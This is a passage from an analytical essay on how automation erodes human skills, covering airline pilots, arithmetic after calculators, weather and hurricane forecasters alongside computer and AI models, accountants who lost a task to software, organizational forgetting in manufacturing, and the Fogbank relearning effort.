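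These studies compare different people at one point in time, so they cannot show how many months without practice it takes for a pilot's skill to decline. But they make it unlikely that a long career protects the skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggested giving long-haul crews more training or letting them fly short routes as well, which assumes that practice would restore the lost skill.

### Air France 447

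In June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the same kind of failure that Casner and colleagues later simulated. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

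One of the co-pilots now had to fly by hand at cruising altitude, where an airliner is sensitive to the controls and has little margin above its stalling speed. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew needed to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust setting while they worked through the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and lost speed, and the stall warning sounded. Although the speed readings soon returned, the co-pilot mostly kept the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The captain came back to the cockpit, but the crew never recognized the stall, and the aircraft fell into the ocean within minutes, killing everyone aboard.

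In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, blamed a chain of events that ran from the blocked probes through the co-pilot's control inputs to the crew's failure to identify the stall. It found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. It also described how the aircraft's signals could have misled the crew. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the right action seem wrong. At times the flight director also showed commands to climb.

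The pilots had never been trained to hand-fly at high altitude, and ordinary flights would not have taught them because pilots use the autopilot there. This points to never-skilling, at least for that task. The BEA did not find that automation had eroded a skill these pilots once had. Haslbeck and colleagues reasonably cite the accident as a sign of inadequate manual skill, but it is not a measurement of skill loss.

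### Official advice to fly by hand

Lowy (2011), in *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill*, reported fears in government and the industry of more fatal accidents caused by pilots who had lost their hands-on instincts. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the FAA told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The alert came 28 years after most of the surveyed 767 pilots had said that their own skills were slipping.

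The alert was voluntary, but later that year the FAA changed its rules to require airlines to train pilots in hand-flown arrivals and departures, recovery from stalls, and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply, ten years after the crash of Air France 447.

In 2016, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had no way of determining how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its advice had changed anything. Auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines, and only two had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in. Tests didn't necessarily show how well pilots flew by hand. A pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most candidates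 turned on the autopilot "as soon as they can", to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

The auditors also cited a 2010 study whose findings on basic control were less reassuring than Casner's. Thirty experienced airline pilots flew maneuvers on basic instruments, and their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. Yet 80 percent of them said they usually hand-flew below 10,000 feet. This suggests that pilots may overestimate their skill, or that following a flight director by hand gives them little practice at flying without one.

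In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA went further and suggested that pilots periodically fly entire departures and arrivals by hand. But it advised airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence for them. Such evidence would be hard to get without records of how much pilots hand-fly. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a longer set of recommended practices, covers manual flying along with monitoring and the use of automation. EASA, the European regulator, has since revised its bulletin to refer airlines to that guidance. Neither regulator's recommendations are mandatory.

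Regulators have some reason for caution, because practice on passenger flights carries risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to a British airport in good weather. They let the speed drop too far, and the tail struck the runway. In interviews, pilots called hand-flying a "catch 22" because they might stray outside the limits while doing it but might lose the skill without practice. Airlines also monitor flight data, which may discourage pilots from hand-flying if they expect questions about a poor approach.

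### Minimum practice for pilots and reactor operators

US regulators set some minimum amounts of practice. Gan and Gan compare the rules for airline pilots with those for nuclear reactor operators.

| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent work | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter |
| What the minimum leaves out | How much of the flight the pilot flies by hand | How much of the shift the operator spends controlling the reactor by hand |

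Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. The testing and practice matter more than the larger number of hours because, as Bainbridge argued, routine monitoring does not maintain the skills needed in an emergency. Airline pilots have regular simulator checks too, but the 2016 audit found that the requirements let them use varying levels of automation.

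The US landing minimum for pilots also looks too low to protect hand-flying skills. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, a rate of about ten in 90 days and more than three times the minimum, yet a quarter of them flew outside licensing limits.

### Weaker skills and fewer accidents

Fatal accidents per flight fell steeply during the decades when cockpit automation spread. The DOT Office of Inspector General and the FAA both say automation made flying safer, though better engines, collision warnings and training also helped.

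This is compatible with a loss of skill, because the danger depends on how often pilots need the skill as well as how good they are. Suppose that automation unexpectedly hands control to the pilots on one flight in 10,000, and that they crash in one of every 100 such cases. That would be one crash per million flights. If better automation then made these events ten times rarer, but lack of practice made pilots twice as likely to crash when one happened, there would be one crash per five million flights, a fifth of the earlier rate.

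Accident records show little about whether pilots are losing skill. According to a UK Civil Aviation Authority review summarized by Ebbatson, the crew's handling of the aircraft was a cause of 29 percent of fatal accidents to large public transport aircraft worldwide from 1997 to 2006. That share would rise if engineers eliminated other causes of accidents faster, so a rise would not prove that pilots were getting worse. To find out, regulators would have to test pilots' hand-flying on the same tasks year after year.

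## Arithmetic after the calculator and forecasting after the computer model

Schools and weather services have records of skill over time that airlines lack. The Dutch testing institute Cito gave some of the same division problems to 12-year-olds in 1997 and 2004, and the US National Weather Service has compared its forecasters with computer guidance for decades. In both fields, people warned in the 1970s that a machine would erode a skill, and we can use these records to check whether those skills declined.

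### The end of the slide rule

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. Sliding one logarithmic scale along another gives the product because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*. The user reads off about three digits and needs a rough estimate of the answer to place the decimal point.

The first handheld scientific calculator, the HP-35, went on sale in 1972 for $395, and HP sold more than 300,000 in three years. In June 1976 Texas Instruments introduced one for $24.95. Because a comparable slide rule cost more, the International Slide Rule Museum considers this the death of the slide rule. Keuffel & Esser, the largest American slide rule manufacturer, made its last one a month later. The last German manufacturers had stopped by 1978, according to Following the Rules' *4.9 Years 1970-1979*.

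The slide-rule industry therefore disappeared four to six years after the HP-35 arrived, but the skill must have lasted longer. An engineer who graduated at 22 in 1975 reached 65 only in 2018. Nobody seems to have measured how many engineers could still use a slide rule in 1995, for example. Most likely, newcomers stopped learning within a few years and the skill disappeared from the profession as older engineers retired.

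This near-total loss of slide-rule skill did little harm because calculators gave engineers the answers they needed faster and with more digits. The slide rule had lost nearly all of its value before people lost the skill, and a broken calculator could be replaced with another. The Naval Academy's associate dean compared celestial navigation to the slide rule, but celestial navigation keeps some value as a backup because a single fault or attack can disable GPS for many ships at once.

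### Calculators in the classroom

Arithmetic was a harder case, because many people thought children should learn it even if a machine could do it. Opinion was already divided by 1977, when *Monograph No. 5*, a collection on calculators in schools, included an article called "Computational Skill is Passé". Others feared that pupils would never learn "the basics". *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986), an article in a Canadian teachers' journal, treated this fear as mistaken and cited more than 150 studies in reply.

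In the same year, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis of 79 studies of calculators in school mathematics. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally developed better paper-and-pencil skills than pupils who didn't. The exception was fourth grade (about ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

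Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54 studies. Pupils improved in calculation and problem solving when calculators were part of the teaching and the tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no harm to pupils' skills. The results from tests without calculators are more relevant here, since a test with a calculator can't measure whether someone has lost the ability to work without one.

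The two meta-analyses make it unlikely that merely having calculators in class harms arithmetic skills. But they mostly compared classes that were still learning arithmetic in the usual way, with or without a calculator, so they can't show what happens if a school system reduces written practice for everyone, perhaps because calculators have made it seem less important.

### Written division in Dutch schools

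In the Netherlands, Cito tested national samples of pupils at the end of primary school in 1987, 1992, 1997 and 2004. Comparing these cohorts can reveal never-skilling, in which later pupils never learn a skill that earlier pupils had. Between 1987 and 2004, performance in written multiplication and division fell by more than one standard deviation, so the average pupil in 2004 did worse than roughly 84 percent of pupils in 1987. The decline accelerated over time. An expert panel had set a level that 70 to 75 percent of pupils should reach, but half reached it in 1997 and 12 percent in 2004.

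To find out why, Hickendorff, Heiser and colleagues (2009), in *Solution strategies and achievement in Dutch complex arithmetic*, went back to the test booklets of 574 pupils from 1997 and 1,044 from 2004. Four division problems appeared in both years. (Some of the numbers below are close substitutes, because Cito planned to reuse the originals.)

| Problem | Correct in 1997 | Correct in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
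| 872 ÷ 4 | 75% | 55% |
| 736 ÷ 32 | 71% | 52% |
| 1536 ÷ 16 | 53% | 36% |
| 9157 ÷ 14 | 44% | 29% |

The researchers classified each solution by its written working. Some pupils used traditional long division. Others subtracted convenient multiples of the divisor. To divide 432 by 12, for example, they might subtract 240 (20 twelves), then 120 (10 twelves), then 72 (6 twelves), and add 20, 10 and 6 to get 36. Many wrote down only an answer and had presumably worked it out in their heads. The last category covered unclear work, wrong procedures and skipped problems.

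Each pupil in 2004 got only three to eight of that year's 13 problems, so a simple average would have mixed up the pupils' ability with the difficulty of their problems. Hickendorff and colleagues instead used statistical models that put all the pupils on one scale, using the four shared problems to link the years. They found that pupils, especially boys, had moved from long division to writing nothing down, which was much less accurate. Pupils had also become less accurate within each of the three main methods.

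The instructions don't explain the first change. Testers told pupils more explicitly in 2004 than in 1997 that they could use the blank space for calculations, yet more pupils left it empty.

Part of the problem was the choice of method, which is easier to fix than a missing skill. *Complex multiplication and division in Dutch educational assessments* (Hickendorff and Van Putten, 2011) describes a follow-up experiment in which some pupils chose to solve a division problem in their heads and then had to write out their working on a similar one. Their chance of a correct answer was on average 16 percentage points higher on the second problem.

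### Was it the teaching or the calculator?

Dutch schools had adopted a new approach called realistic mathematics education, which starts from children's informal methods and gradually shortens them into more standard ones. It also emphasizes mental arithmetic. In *Reform under attack*, a defense of the approach, Marja van den Heuvel-Panhuizen puts the share of textbooks based on it at about 15 percent in 1987 and 100 percent in 2004, so the reform spread over the same years in which written arithmetic declined.

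The link between the teaching reform and pupils' methods is fairly strong. The reformed teaching sequence dropped traditional long division, and Hickendorff and Van Putten found that in 2004 a teacher's approach strongly influenced how pupils tackled division. Multiplication is harder to explain this way, because the reformed lessons still aimed to teach the traditional written method, yet pupils moved away from it and became less accurate with every method.

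Van den Heuvel-Panhuizen objects that the reform never abandoned written procedures, and cites one reformed textbook series with about 750 standard written division problems. Cito also concluded that the newer textbooks slightly improved performance overall, and its estimates of the decline already adjust for which textbook a school used. These findings are decent evidence against blaming particular books, but weaker evidence against blaming the reform, because comparing schools that use different books won't reveal a change in teaching that reached nearly all of them, such as less time for written practice.

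The teaching probably explains much of the change in methods, but it's less clear why accuracy fell within each method. Hickendorff and colleagues knew each pupil's gender, family background and general level in mathematics, but not how much the pupil used a calculator, so their data can't show directly whether calculators played a part. Calculators may well have contributed indirectly by making long division look like a poor use of lesson time.

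Dutch pupils improved at other skills between 1987 and 2004, a lot at estimation and number sense and somewhat at percentages and mental addition and subtraction. These gains make it hard to believe that pupils simply stopped thinking because a machine did the work. Estimation is the part of slide-rule work that calculator users still need, to notice when a wrong key has produced an absurd answer. Schools seem to have kept or improved the skills they emphasized and let others decline.

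Compulsory schooling thus protected the parts of arithmetic that stayed in the lessons, a protection the slide rule didn't have. The tests protected arithmetic less, because Cito sampled pupils to describe the school system, whereas a merchant navy cadet has to pass the Coast Guard's navigation exam to get a license. The 1997 results already showed half of pupils below the expert standard, but van den Heuvel-Panhuizen dates the public attacks on the reform from disappointing results in 2004 and 2005. In *Solving multiplication and division problems*, Fagginger Auer (2016) was still studying how the trend might be reversed.

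Broad measures can also miss a loss like this one. Dutch 15-year-olds still ranked near the top in mathematics in the 2009 round of PISA. Overall PISA scores, which one model of AI risk uses to set its rates, are therefore a poor guide to the loss of any particular skill.

### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions at each point will change. In 1958, US weather forecasters began to receive these calculations early enough to use them. From 1972 they also had Model Output Statistics (MOS), which uses past relationships between the model's output and local weather to produce forecasts such as the chance of rain in a given city.

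Leonard Snellman, the chief scientist of the National Weather Service's Western Region, discussed the division of work between forecasters and computers in *The Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970s* (1969). He sounded more worried in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), where he warned that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. Many did, and he called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly.

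Part of the cause was how managers treated forecasters. When a forecaster departed from the guidance, managers usually criticized a wrong forecast but seldom praised a right one. Some managers also wanted forecasters to handle only the first few hours of the forecast and leave the rest to the computer. Snellman compared this to expecting an athlete to perform under pressure without ever practicing. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators six years later.

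The evidence that forecasts were getting worse was thin. National pressure charts had stopped improving after 1969, and Chicago's forecasts had declined slightly for six years before recovering. Snellman thought forecasters might be contributing less, but acknowledged that the computer models had also stopped improving and that the Chicago figures needed more investigation.

### Scoring people against the machine

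The Western Region's response began in December 1975, when headquarters started scoring each office's rain forecasts against MOS, ranking the offices by how much they had improved on it, and sending out the results every week. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains.

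That winter the region issued its best rain forecasts to date. Forecasters' lead over MOS, which had been narrowing since 1972, widened. It was the largest on record for the later parts of the forecast, which managers had wanted to hand over to the computer. But this was a single winter with no comparison group, described by the program's own headquarters, and MOS was easier to beat in the western states because it was weak there. Snellman doesn't mention any retraining in the meantime, so if the ranking caused the improvement, the forecasters had mostly stopped using their skill but had not yet lost it.

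The weather service's scoring method also affected how useful forecasters appeared. When cloud ceilings at airports fell below 1,000 feet, forecasters had correctly predicted it 28 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for MOS. The official scoring rated the two about equal because it gave little weight to differences in the bad weather that pilots care about. A manager who looked only at those scores could easily have concluded that the forecasters added nothing.

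### What forecasters added in later decades

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, checked how a national team of US forecasters did over the following decades. One of their main measures was the threat score for at least an inch of rain in a day:

threat score = correct forecasts ÷ (correct forecasts + missed events + false alarms)

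For the first day of the forecast, the forecasters beat the two main US models by 20 to 40 percent over about two decades. They beat the better European model by 5 to 15 percent between 2008 and 2012, and that lead nearly doubled during those years. At its long-term rate of progress, the main US global model would have needed about 13 years to match the forecasters' 2012 score. An earlier analysis found a gap of 14 years in 2001, so the forecasters kept about the same lead even though the model improved greatly.

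This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a cancer has been spreading through the profession since the 1970s. Managers have a reason to care about the Weather Prediction Center's rain score because, unlike the Western Region's ranking, it is reported to Congress. The forecasters were also good at judging when to overrule the computer. Their rare changes of 8°F or more to a MOS temperature reduced the error by about 15 percent on average, while their frequent small changes reduced it by only about 5 percent.

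The forecasters did no better at predicting rain than a corrected ensemble, which combines many model runs and adjusts for the models' usual errors. A corrected European ensemble beat them on maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead. Part of their lead over the ordinary models may have come from timing, because they issued their rain forecasts three to seven hours after those models' output arrived. The corrected rain ensemble had only a one-hour disadvantage.

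All of these scores measure what a forecaster adds when using the guidance, not how well the same person would forecast without it. Beyond 36 hours, the team's rain forecasts were almost entirely blends of different models, and from year to year the team's scores closely followed those of the US models (correlations of about 0.9). The retired British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer had told Snellman that forecasters no longer discussed the weather map together every day, and wondered whether they still gained the same insight into the atmosphere. Forecasters may well have lost some of that insight while getting better at correcting computer forecasts. Novak and colleagues cite a 2003 warning by the meteorologist Lance Bosart that further automation could erode even the ability to recognize when the guidance is wrong.

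### Hurricanes and AI models

AI weather models have now put more pressure on the value of that ability. They learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to develop, instead of solving the physical equations step by step. The US National Hurricane Center first used them in real-time forecasting in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that in the Atlantic that season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate than the official forecast from two to five days ahead.

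The gap grew in 2026. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, reported that through September 6 DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30 percent at five days in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific (*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. In August, Google DeepMind announced that it was releasing its cyclone model openly, so any weather service can use it (*WeatherNext*, 2026).

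Official Atlantic hurricane track forecasts in 2025 were more accurate than their average for the previous five years at every range, and errors at one to three days have fallen by roughly 75 percent over about two decades. Forecasters can improve even as their contribution disappears. Suppose a model misses a storm's position by 120 miles on average and forecasters cut that to 100, an improvement of about 17 percent. If years later the model misses by 50 miles and the forecasters by 60, the forecasters' error has fallen by 40 percent, but their changes now make the forecast worse.

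Forecasters still do some things better than the models. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts correctly predicted more cases of rapid strengthening, in which a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, than the models they were compared with. Official forecasts are also steadier. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted track swung back and forth while the official one moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. People deciding whether to evacuate need a forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours, and the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to provide one.

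In 1975, weekly scoring gave forecasters a reason to keep exercising their judgment, because they could still be more accurate than the computer. For storm tracks, though, the case for human adjustment is getting weaker, and a weather service that follows the scores may reasonably stop asking for it. Forecasters would then lose the practice that Snellman wanted to protect.

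## Organizations that forgot a working process

Office software can take over a task so completely that its users never see the steps, whereas a forecaster who corrects a computer's forecast still thinks about the weather every day. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants relied on such office software for years and struggled to do the work when managers replaced the software.

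### Accountants without their software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, is Finnish, has nearly 1,000 employees, and offers services that include keeping other businesses' books. Part of this bookkeeping is fixed-asset accounting. When a client buys a machine or a building, the accountants spread its cost over several years. The client's accounts and its tax return follow different rules, so the amount written off in a given year can differ between them. Someone has to record that difference and carry it forward, or after a few years it is hard to find out why the two sets of figures have diverged. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

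For about a decade the firm did much of this by hand. In 2008 it bought specialized software. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated both sets of figures, filled in a report that looked like the tax office's own form, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. In 2015 senior managers wanted a single system for the whole company and switched to general accounting software. It had no fixed-asset functions, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

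That makes seven years of use. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, gives the period as "over a decade". The 2023 article draws on more interviews, so its dates are probably more accurate.

The researchers came across the case by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at the firm about automation in general, and three experienced accountants said they were now struggling with fixed assets. The researchers went back several times, most recently in September 2020. They held 25 interviews in total with 16 people, including two at the software vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms.

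### Two loops of complacency

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two self-reinforcing loops. One runs through the individual accountant:

1. Fixed-asset work is tedious, so the accountant relies on the software.
2. The software is reliable, so the accountant becomes complacent.
3. The accountant stops following how the software reaches its figures, stops keeping up with tax law, and stops checking the reports.
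4. The accountant's skill fades.
5. Doing the work by hand now looks even harder, so the accountant relies on the software more.

The interviews illustrate the third step. One accountant pasted the software's suggested replies to the tax office. Another often paid little attention during training on new tax rules, because the software would apply them anyway. Since the rules changed every year, an accountant who didn't learn the new ones would have fallen behind even with a perfect memory.

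The other loop involved management. The software saved time and caused no visible trouble, so managers saw no reason to enforce their own precautions. They had appointed one "key user" to attend outside courses and teach everyone else. They encouraged, but did not require, the other accountants to take outside training, and never tested their knowledge. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

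The software also had a function that explained its calculations, which the accountants rarely opened. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the function may even have encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

The evidence that the accountants became complacent is good, but the evidence for a loop is weaker. The interviews show people relying on the software more as it kept working well, but they don't clearly show people relying on it more because their skills had faded, which a loop would require. The accounts are also retrospective, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. According to the 2018 paper, one of the accountants had not done this work before the software arrived, so hers was a case of never-skilling.

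### How the loss came to light

Before the switch, the accountants told managers what they wanted from the new system, but they couldn't give a full list because they didn't know everything the old one did. The firm left out what people had been calling a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation.

No problems appeared at first, but some months later the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences, and an accountant quoted in the 2018 paper said it took about a year to notice. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

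The firm had to hire consultants from the vendor whose software it had just dropped, and they reconstructed the missing amounts. Meanwhile, the accountants worked out the old software's methods from client records they could still open offline. They studied the law, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote their own manuals. Managers organized workshops and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm later tried to automate some repetitive steps again.

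Nobody ever tested the accountants, so it is uncertain how quickly they lost the skill. It could have taken two years or six, and the researchers say they cannot date the loss. The case shows only that seven years of near-total reliance was enough. Clear improvement took about two years from the switch, and full recovery may have taken longer.

The firm was lucky to still have access to people who knew the work. The head of the unit was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting, the team leader had done it by hand, and the vendor had specialists for hire. The firm would have had a harder time if the vendor had gone out of business.

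Buying the software may not have been a mistake. According to *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), the accounting manager still considered it highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard. The software gave the firm seven years of quicker work with fewer errors, followed by perhaps two difficult years after it was removed. Most of the harm came from removing it without first finding out what the accountants could do without it.

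### Measuring forgetting by the hours of labor

Nobody recorded the accountants' skill, but factories record something close to it, which is the number of hours of labor that go into each unit. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft became cheaper to build in a regular way. Each time the total number built doubled, the labor needed for the next one fell by about 20 percent. Economists write this learning curve as:

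labor per unit = *A* × *E*^(−*b*)

Here *A* is a constant, *E* is the factory's experience and *b* measures how fast the factory learns. A *b* of 0.32 gives Wright's 20 percent. In the simple version, *E* is the number of units built so far, so it can only grow and labor per unit can only fall.

Argote, Beckman and Epple's 1990 study of wartime shipyards let experience wear away:

experience this month = *k* × experience last month + units built last month

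Economists estimate *k*, the share of experience kept each month, by finding the value that best fits the record of labor hours. If a yard's recent output predicts its hours better than its older output does, the estimate is below 1. Because economists infer forgetting from these records and never observe it directly, anything else that makes recent output look especially important, or that raises labor hours after a slow period, can be mistaken for forgetting.

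Small differences in *k* lead to large differences in retained knowledge because they compound. After a year without production, a yard that keeps 75 percent of its knowledge each month has about 3 percent left (0.75¹²), while one that keeps 95 percent has about 54 percent left (0.95¹²). The table applies the same calculation to the published estimates.

| Estimate | Kept each month | Left after a year |
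|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues, fastest | 75% | 3% |
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues, slowest | 85% | 14% |
| Liberty ships, rate that kingcnut attributes to Thompson, fastest | 94% | 48% |
| Liberty ships, rate that kingcnut attributes to Thompson, slowest | 97% | 69% |
| Lockheed L-1011, Benkard | 96% | 61% |

### Why the Liberty ship estimates differ

Liberty ships were cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Economists often study them because several yards built the same design quickly and left records.

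The estimates differ partly because *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) accounts for the other vessels the yards were building. If a yard starts work on a different type of vessel, it may build fewer Liberty ships for a few months, and its hours per ship may rise. A model that leaves out the other vessel will attribute that rise to forgetting.

Changes in equipment can distort estimates of forgetting in a similar way. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of how fast the yards learned changed when he added new data on their investment in equipment. He also found that part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of the ships' quality. These findings about learning also matter for forgetting, because economists estimate the two together from the same labor hours. If new cranes cut the hours spent on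 recent ships, recent output will seem to matter more than older output, and the model may wrongly attribute the difference to forgetting.

Forgetting can also look like slower learning when output is steady. Benkard notes in *Learning and Forgetting* that the same data might fit a learning rate of 20 percent with no forgetting or one of 25 percent with 5 percent forgetting. Only a sharp slowdown in output makes it possible to distinguish between the two.

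Thompson's estimate deserves more weight than the original because it accounts for an obvious alternative explanation. The figure of 3 to 6 percent a month is less reliable, because kingcnut takes it from the writer César Hidalgo and it is hard to reconcile with Thompson's statement that the rate may be zero.

### The Lockheed L-1011

Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner, which had the sharp slowdowns needed to test whether an organization forgets. Lockheed built 250 of the planes between 1970 and 1984, and its output ranged from 4 to 42 a year because demand for air travel was volatile. Lockheed gave Benkard the labor hours for nearly every plane.

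The hours Lockheed needed to build each plane followed an ordinary learning curve for the first 112 planes. Plane 112, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, and they were still rising several years later, even though Lockheed had built many more planes by then and a simple learning curve would have predicted a decline.

A simple learning curve left about 45 percent of the variation in the logarithm of labor hours unexplained. Allowing for forgetting reduced that to about 9 percent. In Benkard's preferred version of the model, Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next.

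With Benkard's estimate of 0.63 for *b*, a factory that lost 39 percent of its experience during a year without production would need about 1.36 times as many hours to build its next plane (0.61^(−0.63)). Depreciation also limits how much experience a factory can accumulate. A factory that builds 20 planes a year and keeps 96 percent of its experience each month eventually loses experience as fast as it gains it. Its experience then stays at the equivalent of about 42 recent planes, even if it has built hundreds.

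Benkard attributes the forgetting mostly to people leaving or changing jobs. Building airliners takes a great deal of manual labor, so workers hold much of the experience. When Lockheed laid people off, it often couldn't get the same workers back. Its union contract also let senior workers take junior workers' jobs during layoffs and gave existing staff first claim on new openings. Filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Individual workers probably forgot some of their skills too, since they might spend four weeks on a single assembly before repeating any of it. Benkard's data cannot separate the two causes, but Brachet and David later separated them for ambulance companies.

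Lockheed also began building a shorter version of the plane in 1978. Benkard found that only about 70 percent of experience carried over between the versions, so the first of the new planes needed about 25 percent more labor than an old one would have. He rejected a model with no forgetting, in which costs jumped once when Lockheed started building both versions. That model fit the data about as well overall, but labor hours had begun to rise before the new version arrived and kept rising for about two years afterwards, which a single jump can't explain.

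### Forgetting or missing parts?

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a more mundane explanation from the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They added parts shortages, strikes and the grounding of aircraft already in service to their model, since airlines with grounded aircraft may demand parts from unfinished planes. The model closely tracked the costs of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 and could explain why they rose as output increased without including forgetting. The same approach left a smaller role for forgetting at Lockheed, but the evidence there is weaker because the economists had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute.

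They also looked at strikes, which test forgetting because production workers stop practicing. Costs at both companies rose slightly around a strike and quickly returned to normal. The small rise is strong evidence against the fastest rates of forgetting but not against Benkard's. With his learning rate, a complete stop of three months would raise labor hours by about 70 percent if a factory lost a quarter of its experience each month, but by only about 8 percent if it lost 4 percent. The quick return to normal counts somewhat against his estimate. But supervisors and managers worked on the production line during the strikes, so the companies never stopped practicing entirely.

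A loss of about 4 percent a month is better treated as a high estimate for a factory than a typical one. Benkard points out that researchers had documented organizational forgetting in only three industries: aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three depend heavily on labor and have high staff turnover. A chemical plant, where much of the learning goes into adjusting the process, might lose expertise more slowly.

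These estimates come from the yards and Lockheed, where production slowed down and sped up but did not stop for years. The formula extrapolates from those months to longer gaps. At a loss of 4 percent a month, less than 1 percent of a factory's experience would remain after ten years, but nobody has checked whether the rate stays constant for that long.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by US submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until the late 1980s. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads, which required making Fogbank again.

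When the National Nuclear Security Administration set out to refurbish W76 nuclear warheads, it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in them. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left. The agency had to relearn the process and build a new plant.

Los Alamos National Laboratory described what happened next in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* the same year. Engineers tried to reproduce the old plant, but some design records were vague, and equipment they had thought equivalent to the original differed slightly. The new material failed its quality requirements. With the deadline approaching, they tried several solutions at once and changed many parts of the process. The plant was producing usable Fogbank by 2008, but at first nobody understood why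 the earlier material had failed.

The cause turned out to be a modern cleaning step that removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original ingredient had contained enough of the impurity to change the material's form slightly, and later stages of the process depended on that form. The old records included no instruction to keep the impurity because the people who wrote them didn't know it mattered.

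Restarting Fogbank production took about eight years from the decision to refurbish the warheads, after a gap of roughly two decades. GAO estimated that the Fogbank problems caused a $69 million cost overrun and delayed the warhead program by at least one year. The eight years include planning and construction, so relearning alone took less time. The $69 million excludes what the agency had already budgeted for production.

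### Knowledge held only in practice

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had argued in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that something like this could happen to nuclear weapons as a whole. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. From interviews with weapons designers and the history of several bomb programs, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that design depends on judgment, which newcomers develop by working alongside experienced designers and seeing how tests turn out. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, the ability might be lost even though the documents survived. A later generation would then have to reinvent the weapons, though it would know that they can work.

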